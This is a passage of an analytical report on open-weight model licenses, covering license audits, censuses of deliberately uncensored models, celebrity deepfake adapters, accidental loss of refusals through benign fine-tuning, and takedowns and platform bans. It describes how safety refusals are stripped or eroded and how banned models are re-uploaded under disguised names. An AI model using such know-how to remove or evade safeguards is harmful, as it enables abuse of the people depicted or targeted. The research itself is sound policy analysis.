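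The team then reported 60 conflicts to developers, favoring popular, active projects and problems that a change to the license information could fix. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and hadn't answered the other 40, so the share confirmed if all had replied could be anywhere from 18% to 85%. Six of the 11 confirmed cases were MIT-licensed applications that used a model under an OpenRAIL or Llama license, and the developers had fixed four of those.

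Some developers agree when someone tells them their labels are wrong. But their agreement isn't a legal finding, and a developer may find it easier to edit a license file than to argue. The denials are equally weak evidence that the other nine had complied.

### What an audit of breaches would have to read

An audit would first have to establish where each application gets its weights to find real breaches. Code that names the original model page suggests a direct download, while a local folder, a bundled file or the developer's own copy suggests redistribution. In the second case, the auditor would have to open the installation files. The February 2026 audit couldn't do this because it retrieved only READMEs and files that looked like licenses or notices, and skipped anything over 300 megabytes.

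It is feasible to trace each route from model to application separately. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a security study, traced 16,977 models it had flagged as vulnerable through GitHub code, software packages, fine-tunes and Spaces, the Hub's web applications. It found 657 of the models in Spaces. A license audit could use the same routes to separate code that merely names a model from packages that contain it and services that run it.

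The auditor would next have to read the license that applied to that version of the model, because licenses in the same category can prohibit different things. Jewitt and colleagues give surveillance and medical decision-making as examples of what AI-specific licenses prohibit. StarCoder's license bans medical advice meant to replace a professional's, but its list of prohibited uses doesn't mention surveillance.

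The next step is to look for the restrictions everywhere the developer could have put them, including terms of service, product documentation and license files deep inside a repository. Searching by filename isn't enough. When the February team compared its method with a full scan of 380 applications, the method had found every license in only 48.9% of them and had missed all the licenses in 15.0%. The auditor should also ask whether the developer has separate permission from the model's owner, since that permission may not appear in any public file.

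All of this tests only whether developers passed the terms on. Whether anyone broke a use restriction depends on what the application does. For example, checking whether a coding assistant reproduces StarCoder's restrictions does not reveal whether anyone uses it to generate malware.

For the duty to pass terms on, the calculation is simple:

breach rate = share of applications that distribute or host the model × share of those that omit the required terms.

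Nobody has published what share of the 314 StarCoder applications distribute or host the model, or what share of those leave out the terms, but 314 applications are few enough for researchers to read by hand. If, hypothetically, 15% distributed or hosted the model and 80% of those left out the terms, about 38 would be in breach.

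## Whether safety restrictions survive in modified models

A modified model can include the original model's full license and still answer requests that the original would refuse. Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose, while others weaken them by accident when they train the model for a harmless task. License terms might deter deliberate removal, but they do little to prevent accidental weakening.

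### Uncensored models on the Hub

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 12,360 repositories on the Hub. Of these, 3,471 are original uncensored models, meaning models whose makers intentionally changed their safety behavior, and 8,164 are compressed copies, or about 2.4 per original. The rest are 547 merges and 178 datasets.

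To find them, the company searched the Hub for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 uploaders it already knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them into categories and rejected 30.3% as false matches.

No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The 30.3% shows only that the keywords were broad. The search would probably miss a model with an ordinary name and a blank card, and someone who is breaking a license has a reason to choose such a name. The census may therefore undercount uncensored models derived from restrictively licensed ones. It also counts repositories, so the same weights can appear several times, and it leaves out other hosting sites and private sharing.

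10a Labs summarizes two earlier studies that found broadly similar totals. Sokhansanj (2025) profiled 8,608 uncensored models on the Hub, and Lin and colleagues (2025) identified about 11,000. Sokhansanj also found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The census classified repositories without testing how the models respond, so some of its 3,471 originals may refuse more often than their names suggest.

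The company also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the true number is probably higher.

Before November 2025, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Afterward, they published about 338 a month. 10a Labs attributes the increase to these models becoming much easier to make, which also means uploaders lose less if they have to delete one.

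### Uncensored models by family

The census reports which families the models came from, but not their licenses. Of all the repositories, 57% derive from Western models. Llama accounts for 52% of those whose base model the company could identify, or about 30% of the total (0.57 × 0.52). Gemma accounts for 17% of the Western group, or about 10% of the total. Qwen accounts for 80% of the 38% that derive from Chinese models, or about 30% of the total.

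Llama's terms restrict use, as did Gemma's until after the census ended. Most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 license, including all the Qwen2 and Qwen3 models listed in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). One exception is Qwen2.5-72B, which has a separate Qwen license according to *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025).

Llama and Qwen have equal shares of uncensored models, but people have built far more derivatives of every kind on Qwen. If they uncensored both families at the same rate, Qwen would have several times as many uncensored models as Llama. The equal shares therefore don't show that use restrictions make no difference. The next table divides each family's share by its total derivatives, using mid-2026 counts from Hugging Face.

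| Family | Uncensored repositories (estimated) | All derivatives | Uncensored per 1,000 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3,660 | About 32,000 | About 114 |
| Qwen | 3,760 | 151,448 | About 25 |
| Gemma | 1,200 | Up to 82,506 | At least 15 |

By this measure, Llama's rate is more than four times Qwen's. If Llama's terms deterred people from uncensoring it, one would expect its rate to be lower than Qwen's. Gemma's rate is uncertain because Google's total includes other models. If Gemma made up half of that total, its rate would be about 29, close to Qwen's.

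These figures are rough, partly because the derivative counts are several months newer than the census. The Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research says Qwen gained 180 to 210 new repositories a day in 2026. At that pace, Qwen would have had about 122,000 when the census ended, and its rate would be about 31. The figures also depend on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 for Qwen in March but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. The broader counts would lower Qwen's rate further.

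Llama's total is probably too low because of missing parent tags, and the census may include some untagged models that Hugging Face's count missed. But Llama's total would have to be well over 100,000 derivatives for its rate to fall to Qwen's. Even Meta's total for all its models, which the same report implies is about 58,000, would leave the rate at about 63.

The comparison also pools two years during which the popular model families changed. Llama was the usual starting point for much of 2024, so uncensored models from that year would include many Llama derivatives. Comparing new models from the same period avoids this problem. In each quarter after mid-2025, Chinese models were the base for 43% to 51% of new uncensored repositories. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 70% of all new language-model derivatives in February 2026.

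If 700 of every 1,000 new derivatives came from Chinese models and 300 from others, and each group included 50 uncensored models, then 7.1% of the derivatives of Chinese models would be uncensored, compared with 16.7% for the rest. This gap is smaller than the one between Qwen and Llama but is in the same direction. These figures are approximate because Lambert and Brand left out most compressed copies, which make up two thirds of the census.

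The data do not establish that use restrictions encourage people to uncensor models, because other factors affect the totals. Developers may have more reason to uncensor a model that refuses more often. Model size matters, since 41% of the uncensored repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen's smaller models also have many derivatives. The totals depend on a few people's habits, since 22 uploaders made 31% of the originals and the most prolific prefer very different model families.

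Llama's license could also have raised the uncensored rate by deterring developers who didn't want to uncensor the model. This would have made the average derivative less safe without adding any uncensored models. Llama has about 28,500 derivatives that aren't uncensored. If the license deterred a quarter of the developers who would have made such models, but nobody who wanted to uncensor one, there would have been about 38,000 under a permissive license. The uncensored rate would then have been about 88 per 1,000 instead of 114.

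That would explain only part of the gap with Qwen, but it fits the earlier argument that license terms most affect established companies, which have little interest in removing refusals.

### Deepfake variants of image models

An image generator that has never learned what a particular woman looks like can't produce a convincing picture of her, even without safeguards. Someone who wants such pictures trains a small adapter on photographs of her. This adds an ability to the model without necessarily removing any safety training, so the only restriction at stake is the one in the license.

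Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these variants on Civitai by collecting every model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. About 80% were adapters. Some of the people depicted weren't celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The count relies on uploaders' tags, and the researchers chose not to generate any images.

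Researchers hand-labeled 15,349 reasonably popular Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, based on their names and descriptions. Of the 2,083 that imitated a real person, 96% depicted women.

| Share of variants that imitate a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| FLUX | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

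FLUX had the higher share on both sites, even though the best-known FLUX model's license bars commercial use, which Stable Diffusion's early licenses allow. FLUX's more realistic images and ease of adaptation explain this better than its license does. The number of new celebrity variants on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out.

The sites also differ a great deal within each family. A Stable Diffusion variant has the same license wherever its maker uploads it, yet these variants were about 40 times as common on Civitai. Part of that gap comes from the sampling, because the Civitai sample included only adapters. The sites also attract different people and had different rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai banned suggestive images of real people but not the models that could make them. (It banned the models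 themselves in 2025.)

Hawkins and colleagues checked the variants against the sites' rules, not the model licenses, so their figures don't show how many breached a license. Stable Diffusion's original OpenRAIL license forbids using the model to harass people or break the law. That would cover many sexual images made without consent, but it less clearly covers publishing the adapter, which can also produce harmless portraits. What counts as illegal use also depends on local law, and at the time of the study, laws mostly covered sharing such images, not making them. The FLUX counts don't separate the non-commercial [dev] model from [schnell], whose Apache license doesn't forbid any uses.

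A non-commercial license wouldn't have worried most of these uploaders either. The celebrity variants had earned tips worth roughly $1,500 in total on Civitai, or about four cents per variant. Some uploaders may have made money elsewhere, but the tips were too small to have motivated most of them.

Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The threat of losing a license is unlikely to deter someone willing to risk prison to make this material.

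### Refusals lost by accident

The census counts only models whose makers meant to change their safety behavior. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes how a well-meaning developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for an ordinary task. If the developer then publishes the model or offers it online, people with worse intentions can use it.

How often this happens depends on the training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Standard fine-tuning substantially weakened the safety of both, though less than training on harmful material did. A developer looking at the math problems would have no reason to expect this.

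*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested a model on 520 harmful prompts and scored how harmful its answers were. The average score was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless examples, so the training did no measurable damage. But the score rose to 2.03 when the fine-tuning used harmless examples that the model had mostly refused at first. Learning to answer those apparently made the model more willing to answer harmful requests too.

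The two papers used different data and different measures, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe, or that fine-tuning always destroys refusals. The greatest risk may be in fields where safe and unsafe questions look alike. For example, a company training a model to answer a hospital's questions about poisons would have to teach it to answer many questions it had learned to refuse.

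Bengio and colleagues describe a stranger side effect, in which models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Damage to a model's safety restrictions from fine-tuning may be repairable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads a model to refuse, and that this explains both why refusals are fragile and why they can recover. If that is right, a developer who notices the problem has a good chance of fixing it. But someone building a math tutor has little reason to test how it responds to requests for malware, so they may not notice.

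Nobody knows how many models on the Hub have lost refusals this way. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a parent model and a fine-tune. If accidental damage affected 2% of these, a figure made up for illustration, that would be about 3,800 models, slightly more than all the originals in the census. Many of the parents never had refusals to lose, but accidental loss could plausibly be as common as deliberate removal.

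### Why a ban on misuse misses accidents

Fine-tuning Gemma to teach arithmetic breaks no use restriction. A developer who does this can follow Google's terms exactly, copy the restrictions into her own license, and still publish a model that is more likely than the original to help with a crime. Anyone who then uses the model to commit a crime breaches the restrictions, but the model's refusals no longer help enforce them.

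Stricter wording wouldn't necessarily help. The FLUX license forbids people to circumvent restrictions or enable disabled functions, but circumvention normally implies intent. A clause that made developers liable for damaging restrictions by accident would cover more cases, but it would also deter careful developers who couldn't be sure what their training had done.

A testing requirement would suit the problem better. The license could require anyone who publishes a fine-tune to run the same harmful prompts on the original model and the fine-tune, and to report both results on the model card. OpenRAIL-M already comes close, because it requires a card at least as good as the original. If the original card includes safety test results, the fine-tune's card arguably must include them too. But uploaders often leave cards blank, so many would probably ignore a testing requirement as well.

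Better training methods avoid that difficulty. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved safety much more effectively than standard fine-tuning, with competitive results on the math problems. If popular fine-tuning software used such a method by default, it would help preserve refusals even when the people who modified the models had never read a license. Anyone who wanted to remove the refusals could still turn the method off.

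### Removing abilities before release

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model, so that others have less to unlock. The Chinese company Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse.

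Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws, comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot trained the same model with and without the cuts, so the difference of 9.5 percentage points is a direct estimate of their effect. Research on licenses lacks this kind of comparison.

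The cuts had a modest effect. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the uncut version, but the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably partly because finding software flaws draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. In addition, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training. The cuts presumably applied only to that later stage, leaving whatever K3 had already learned about hacking in the weights.

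Leaving an ability out of a model still has advantages over prohibiting its use in a license. The omission limits everyone who downloads the model, including people a license could not bind, and modified versions also lack the ability unless someone trains it back in.

However, the cuts restrict a security engineer testing her own company's systems as much as they restrict an attacker. A license can, at least on paper, forbid attacks and allow defense. Under either approach, an attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can instead download DeepSeek's model, which scored almost five points higher on Moonshot's test.

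It is less clear how well Moonshot's cuts will last. Bengio and colleagues consider safeguards for open-weight models generally immature. Developers can train a finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others can reverse this with a little further training. Filtering the data before a model first learns from it appears more durable, and seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Moonshot's cuts may be less durable than filtering if they came late in training.

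Kimi's size also gives it some protection. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its 3 trillion parameters fill about 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer can load into memory, so few people could retrain the model to restore the missing skill. If the same skill were missing from an 8-billion-parameter model, thousands of hobbyists with a single graphics card each could try to restore it.

Moonshot has used both data cuts and license terms, for different purposes. Its license for the earlier Kimi K3 allows use, modification and distribution, but requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed. It also requires products above certain user or revenue thresholds to display Moonshot's branding.

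## Enforcement by developers, platforms and courts

License terms depend on someone noticing a breach and acting on it. Few such cases are on record, and none of those described below went to court.

| Year | Who acted | Against whom | Ground | What became of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stability AI | Runway, a company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Alleged leak of intellectual property | It stayed up, and Stability AI withdrew the request |
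| 2023 | Meta | 403 GitHub repositories connected with the leaked LLaMA model | Copyright | GitHub acted on the notice, but the weights kept circulating |
| 2023 | Hugging Face, by its account at a rightsholder's request | The uploader of a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing | A license clause against political use | Hugging Face removed it |
| 2026 | A user of the social network X | Cursor, which makes a coding assistant | Undisclosed use of Kimi K2.5 | Cursor admitted the connection and kept the product |

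### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial license. A week later, someone posted a link to all of them on the forum 4chan. Other people then put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop reported that anyone could get the model through several torrents. Torrents pass a file between users' computers, so there is no central host that could be asked to remove it.

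Meta sent takedown requests to the websites. In a notice to GitHub on March 20, Meta (2023) objected to a repository called llama-dl and other users' copies of it. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta's agent had looked at a representative number of the copies and believed that most or all of the rest were infringing too.

The notice relies on copyright and doesn't mention the research license. A website that promptly removes allegedly infringing material generally avoids liability for it, so it has good reason to comply without checking whether the claim would win in court. The uploader can object, but Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that under US law this means giving up anonymity. A developer can therefore get a model taken down even if, as Henderson and Lemley argue, nobody owns a copyright in the weights. Weak complaints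 sometimes fail. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry, but restored it after taking legal advice.

The takedowns didn't stop people from building on LLaMA. Stanford researchers had announced Alpaca, a fine-tune of the smallest LLaMA model, a week before the notice to GitHub, and another academic team announced a fine-tune called Vicuna at the end of March. Both were research projects, which Meta's license allowed. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so people needed the original model to reconstruct Vicuna. The license evidently influenced this choice, although anyone with the leaked files could also reconstruct Vicuna.

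Meta replaced the research-only approach within five months, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a license that let most companies use it commercially.

### Removal requests on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's public log of removal requests, *takedown-notices*, lists a request from Stability AI, dated October 20, 2022, to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI described the model as a leak of its intellectual property, but Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, had published this version itself. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, put a warning on the repository and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

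Runway's chief executive replied that the model had an OpenRAIL license and that there had been no breach. Stability AI then withdrew the request. The license restricted use, but it also gave everyone an irrevocable right to modify the earlier versions and distribute the results, which probably helped this derivative stay online. A year later, more Spaces used Stable Diffusion 1.5 than any other model.

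Gorwa and Veale describe a removal based on a use restriction. In 2023, Hugging Face's staff took down a model that could apparently make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing anything the user liked. The uploader had built it with a free voice-conversion program whose license prohibited illegal, religious and political activities, and the staff cited that clause. They also removed a related repository named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname people use to mock Xi. The log contains no request for that second removal.

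It is unclear who was behind the request. Hugging Face at first hid the sender's identity, but after journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, it said the request had come from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether Chinese officials had applied pressure. In 2021 the Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar voice programs for breaking Chinese law, but many remained available in Europe. A private license may therefore have worked on Hugging Face where an appeal to Chinese law had failed on GitHub.

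This is the clearest recorded case of a use restriction leading to a derivative's removal, and the derivative seems to have been political satire. The case gives reason to doubt that such clauses will mainly stop dangerous uses.

The case also shows how much judgment this kind of enforcement requires. Hugging Face's content policy bars material that violates "an applicable License", and uploaders can attach almost any license, so moderators may have to decide what counts as political or, under OpenRAIL, whether a fake image is realistic. Under European law, by contrast, a platform generally has to remove material only when it can recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that a file is an exact copy of another could meet that standard, but a complaint that somebody is using a model to predict crimes usually couldn't, because the evidence isn't on the platform.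 Gorwa and Veale conclude that if platforms end up doing the enforcing, licenses are just a costlier and less consistent form of content moderation.

### How many requests developers make

Black Forest Labs has described its enforcement in more detail than most developers have. In February 2026 it said it looks for patterns of misuse among people who build on its open models and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses. It may also ban users or developers. It didn't say how many requests it had sent or how many recipients had complied.

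The company's licenses support these requests for only some of its models. A complaint about misuse of one of its Apache-licensed models has to rely on the law or the website's own rules.

Hugging Face's log is a rough guide to how often anyone complains. In November 2023 it listed ten requests from companies and governments, according to Gorwa and Veale. Osborne and colleagues had counted 348,181 models on the site the month before, or about 35,000 for every request. In July 2024 the log's index was 868 bytes long, according to Hugging Face's file listing, which is enough for a few dozen short entries at most. One of the newer entries was a second request from Stability AI, dated May 28, 2024. Others, such as one from a Danish copyright group, may not have concerned model licenses.

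Apparent breaches were far more common. A simple search would have found the hundreds of models that broke Meta's naming rule, for example. Developers may have complained to some uploaders privately, and the Winnie-the-Pooh case shows that the log doesn't include the reason for every removal. Still, an ordinary uploader who broke a license term had little reason to expect a formal complaint, so for most people the probability of enforcement in the earlier deterrence condition was probably close to zero.

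More serious breaches may be no easier to prevent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public, and cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, a use that Meta's terms prohibited.

### The lack of court rulings

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer can enforce a license on model weights. The nearest recent case concerned code. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by anonymous programmers who had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking source code from public GitHub repositories. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the court found that the programmers hadn't made it clear enough that they wanted to pursue a theory about AI inputs. The ruling concerned how they argued their case and did not change the legal status of model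 licenses.

Developers have a reason to avoid a test case. If Meta sued a fine-tuner and the court held that copyright doesn't cover weights, websites could safely ignore future takedown notices for weights from Meta or any other developer. A takedown request costs little and carries much less of that risk. Developers may not have sued because they value the legal uncertainty, or because they haven't found a breach that cost them enough to justify a lawsuit, so the absence of lawsuits doesn't necessarily mean that they regard their licenses as worthless.

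### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-known recent dispute over a model license was about attribution. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 and presented the coding model as its own, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed the requests, and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor soon confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5.

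Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Kimi K2.5, keeps the usual MIT terms but also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the Kimi name. Cursor was worth $29.3 billion, so it had very likely passed the revenue threshold.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an "authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, a firm that hosts models. A separate agreement can replace the terms of a public license, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke any rule without seeing the agreement with Fireworks. One of Cursor's founders said it was a mistake not to name the base model, and Cursor said it would do so next time.

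Public embarrassment thus got Cursor to give credit, or at least promise to, without legal action. But this worked only because Cursor had neglected to block the method Fynn used, which it had blocked in its previous model and quickly blocked again. Other firms may be selling modified models whose origins nobody has discovered.

A commercial license is meant to govern derivatives like Composer 2. Cursor sells access to the model without publishing its weights, so it is also missing from counts of derivatives on the Hub. Cursor says its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing that went into the model.

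### Gates and ungated copies

Gating a model gives its developer a record of who accepted the terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that visitors to a gated model on Hugging Face often need only click a button and share their username and email address, though some developers ask for more. For Llama 2, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. But it didn't verify people's contact details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that such gates could amount to "friction theatre".

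Users notice access gates. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of user discussions on Hugging Face, counted 85 about permission to access a model and five about licensing. These counts don't measure the relative importance of gates and licenses, because a gate stops people until they ask for access, whereas someone confused by a license can ignore it and carry on.

Gating doesn't stop a model from spreading once one person has the file. Meta approved each person's access to LLaMA individually, but the model leaked after a week. Two US senators later told Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Stricter vetting would only have reduced the number of people who could leak the model.

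A download gate is even weaker when the model's license is permissive. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents a family of models released under Apache 2.0, but people must accept a use policy before downloading them. Apache 2.0 allows anyone who has downloaded the models to republish them without the gate, so others can get them without accepting the policy.

Some gated models have ungated copies, including Unsloth's copy of FLUX.1 [schnell] and SceneWorks' quantized copy of the larger FLUX.2 [klein]. Such copies can be legal, since many licenses allow redistribution. Nobody seems to have counted them. Researchers could find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, because identical files have identical hashes. They would need another method for quantized copies, whose contents differ from the original.

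Hugging Face once considered gating a harmful model to contain it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board and then used to make more than 30,000 posts there. Staff couldn't think of a license or gate that would limit the model to research, so they blocked access to it completely.

### Civitai's removal of models of real people

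Websites can remove far more models under their own rules than developers have removed through licenses. After banning models designed to imitate real people in 2025, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is more than a hundred times the number of repositories in Meta's notice to GitHub.

Civitai could apply one rule to adapters for both Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 [schnell], even though FLUX.1 [schnell] has no use restrictions. It didn't need to own a copyright, prove that an uploader had accepted any terms or interpret the licenses of different base models. As with its temporary ban on SD3 models, Civitai was protecting its own business, this time under pressure from payment processors.

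The ban came with a short grace period, which gave users time to save copies. They organized on Discord, a chat service, and some shared a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Civitai itself had begun to offer private storage in 2024 that let users keep models it had removed from the site.

Nobody can recall the copies of a model on people's own computers. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) flagged 33,804 of the 221,304 Civitai models and other files they surveyed as imitations of real people. They note that such files can still circulate privately after a ban. 10a Labs found that repackaging also keeps uncensored language models available.

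Image models that break hub rules also remain available through CivArchive, an archive site that publishes no content policy and mostly links to files stored elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites and identified 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual images. They report that 11.99% remained accessible through CivArchive after the original site had banned them. It is unclear whether that is a share of all the models (about 2,900) or only of the 8,318 on CivArchive (about 1,000).

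They also found a surge of Civitai models on CivArchive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. But CivArchive copies its listings from other sites, so a few archivists could have caused the surge without any developer moving. Developers also kept publishing on Civitai, adding 451 new models of this kind in April and 446 in May.

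### Reach after removal

If the 50,000 and 5,000 figures are roughly right, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share that survived is higher, because 404 Media could count only the copies it found on one site. People probably saved the most popular models first, so that tenth may have accounted for much more than a tenth of the use.

But the copies became much harder to find. On Civitai, a visitor could search for a celebrity's name and see sample pictures. On Hugging Face, the re-uploaded models had names like "LORA" or "Test model", and searching for the celebrity didn't bring them up. Users had to know about a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get a link to the copy.

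The *Monet* search shows how well this hid them. It used 99 keywords and found only 621 models of any prohibited kind on Hugging Face, far fewer than the 5,000 that 404 Media had found with a list of deleted files. Hugging Face may have removed some of the copies between the two searches, but a keyword search would have missed most of them anyway.

Disguising the models hides them from casual users as well as moderators, so the copies survive but may lose most of their audience. Suppose, with invented figures, that the surviving models had accounted for 60% of the original downloads and now get a tenth as many as before. Total downloads would then have fallen by 94%. But the ban might have made almost no difference to someone who wants to harass a particular woman and knows where to look.

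No one has published download figures for the same models before and after the ban, so the size of the fall is unknown. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads for the models on CivArchive and 1,549 for those on Civitai. This difference is probably due to archivists preferring popular models and CivArchive's numbers including downloads from the original sites, rather than to the audience moving.

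Hugging Face could reduce the number of copies. 404 Media matched them to the deleted originals using a spreadsheet that included the files' hashes, and Hugging Face could check new uploads against the same list, though changing a single byte of a file would defeat the check. It could also look at who is behind the archive, since Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of CivArchive's backup files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts.

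## What developers know and say about model licenses

An uploader who breaks a license term will probably never hear from the model's developer. How people treat model licenses therefore depends largely on what they want and what they think the terms mean. Surveys and interviews are the most direct evidence of both, but they are poor evidence of how many derivatives a license prevents, because someone who reads the terms and chooses another model leaves nothing to count.

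### Why four developers chose use restrictions

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, interviewed four AI researchers and software developers for half an hour each. All four had released projects under licenses with use restrictions in the previous two years. The projects included language and code models, robotics software and computer vision software.

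The interviewees wanted to share their work openly but worried about how people might use it, and ordinary open-source licenses didn't address that worry. The roboticist, for example, wanted to forbid uses that destroy people or property, which software licenses don't mention. Another interviewee found that Apache 2.0 wasn't written with machine learning in mind.

Interviewees were less keen on writing licenses. One said licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Another decided against altering an open-source license because users would struggle to tell the altered version from the original. Interviewees thought it would be easier to tick boxes on a questionnaire that generated the license.

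The researchers also sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 kinds. Nearly all the licenses banned discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but developers had adapted the other bans to their projects. A license for code models, for instance, added a ban on malware. McDuff and colleagues want a standard set of core clauses with optional additions, so that users don't have to study a new list for every model.

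These interviews are weak evidence of why developers in general choose restrictions. Nobody in the sample had rejected such a license or built on a model that carried one. The researchers asked interviewees what they thought the restrictions would achieve, but the paper doesn't report the answers, so it is unclear whether the interviewees expected to prevent misuse or mainly wanted to state their disapproval of it. Daniel McDuff, Jenny Lee and Danish Contractor, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped write an earlier proposal for licenses of this kind.

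### The rise and relative decline of RAIL licenses

In January 2024 the same team counted 174,163 models with a license label on the Hub. RAIL licenses accounted for 24.0% of them, second to Apache's 38.1%. They ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

The 41,700 models include fine-tunes that kept their parent model's license label, so not all of them reflect a separate decision to restrict use. Image generators were the most common type of model under licenses with use restrictions, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion.

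In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had licenses.

| Date | Models with a RAIL license | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The 2025 paper describes adoption as increasing, and the number of models did increase, but the share halved. (The 12.1% must be a share of licensed models, because the paper puts open-source licenses at 61.5%, and 61.5% of 1.7 million would exceed the number of models with any license.) If we ignore deletions and relabeling, the share of RAIL licenses fell further among new models, from about 28% of the licensed models added during 2023 to about 8% of those added between January 2024 and the 2025 count. The true fall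 may be larger, since the later paper doesn't distinguish RAIL licenses from others with use restrictions and may have counted more of them.

Developers may have lost interest in use restrictions. But the share would also have fallen if their opinions had stayed the same and they had switched from building on Stable Diffusion to building on Apache-licensed models such as Qwen.

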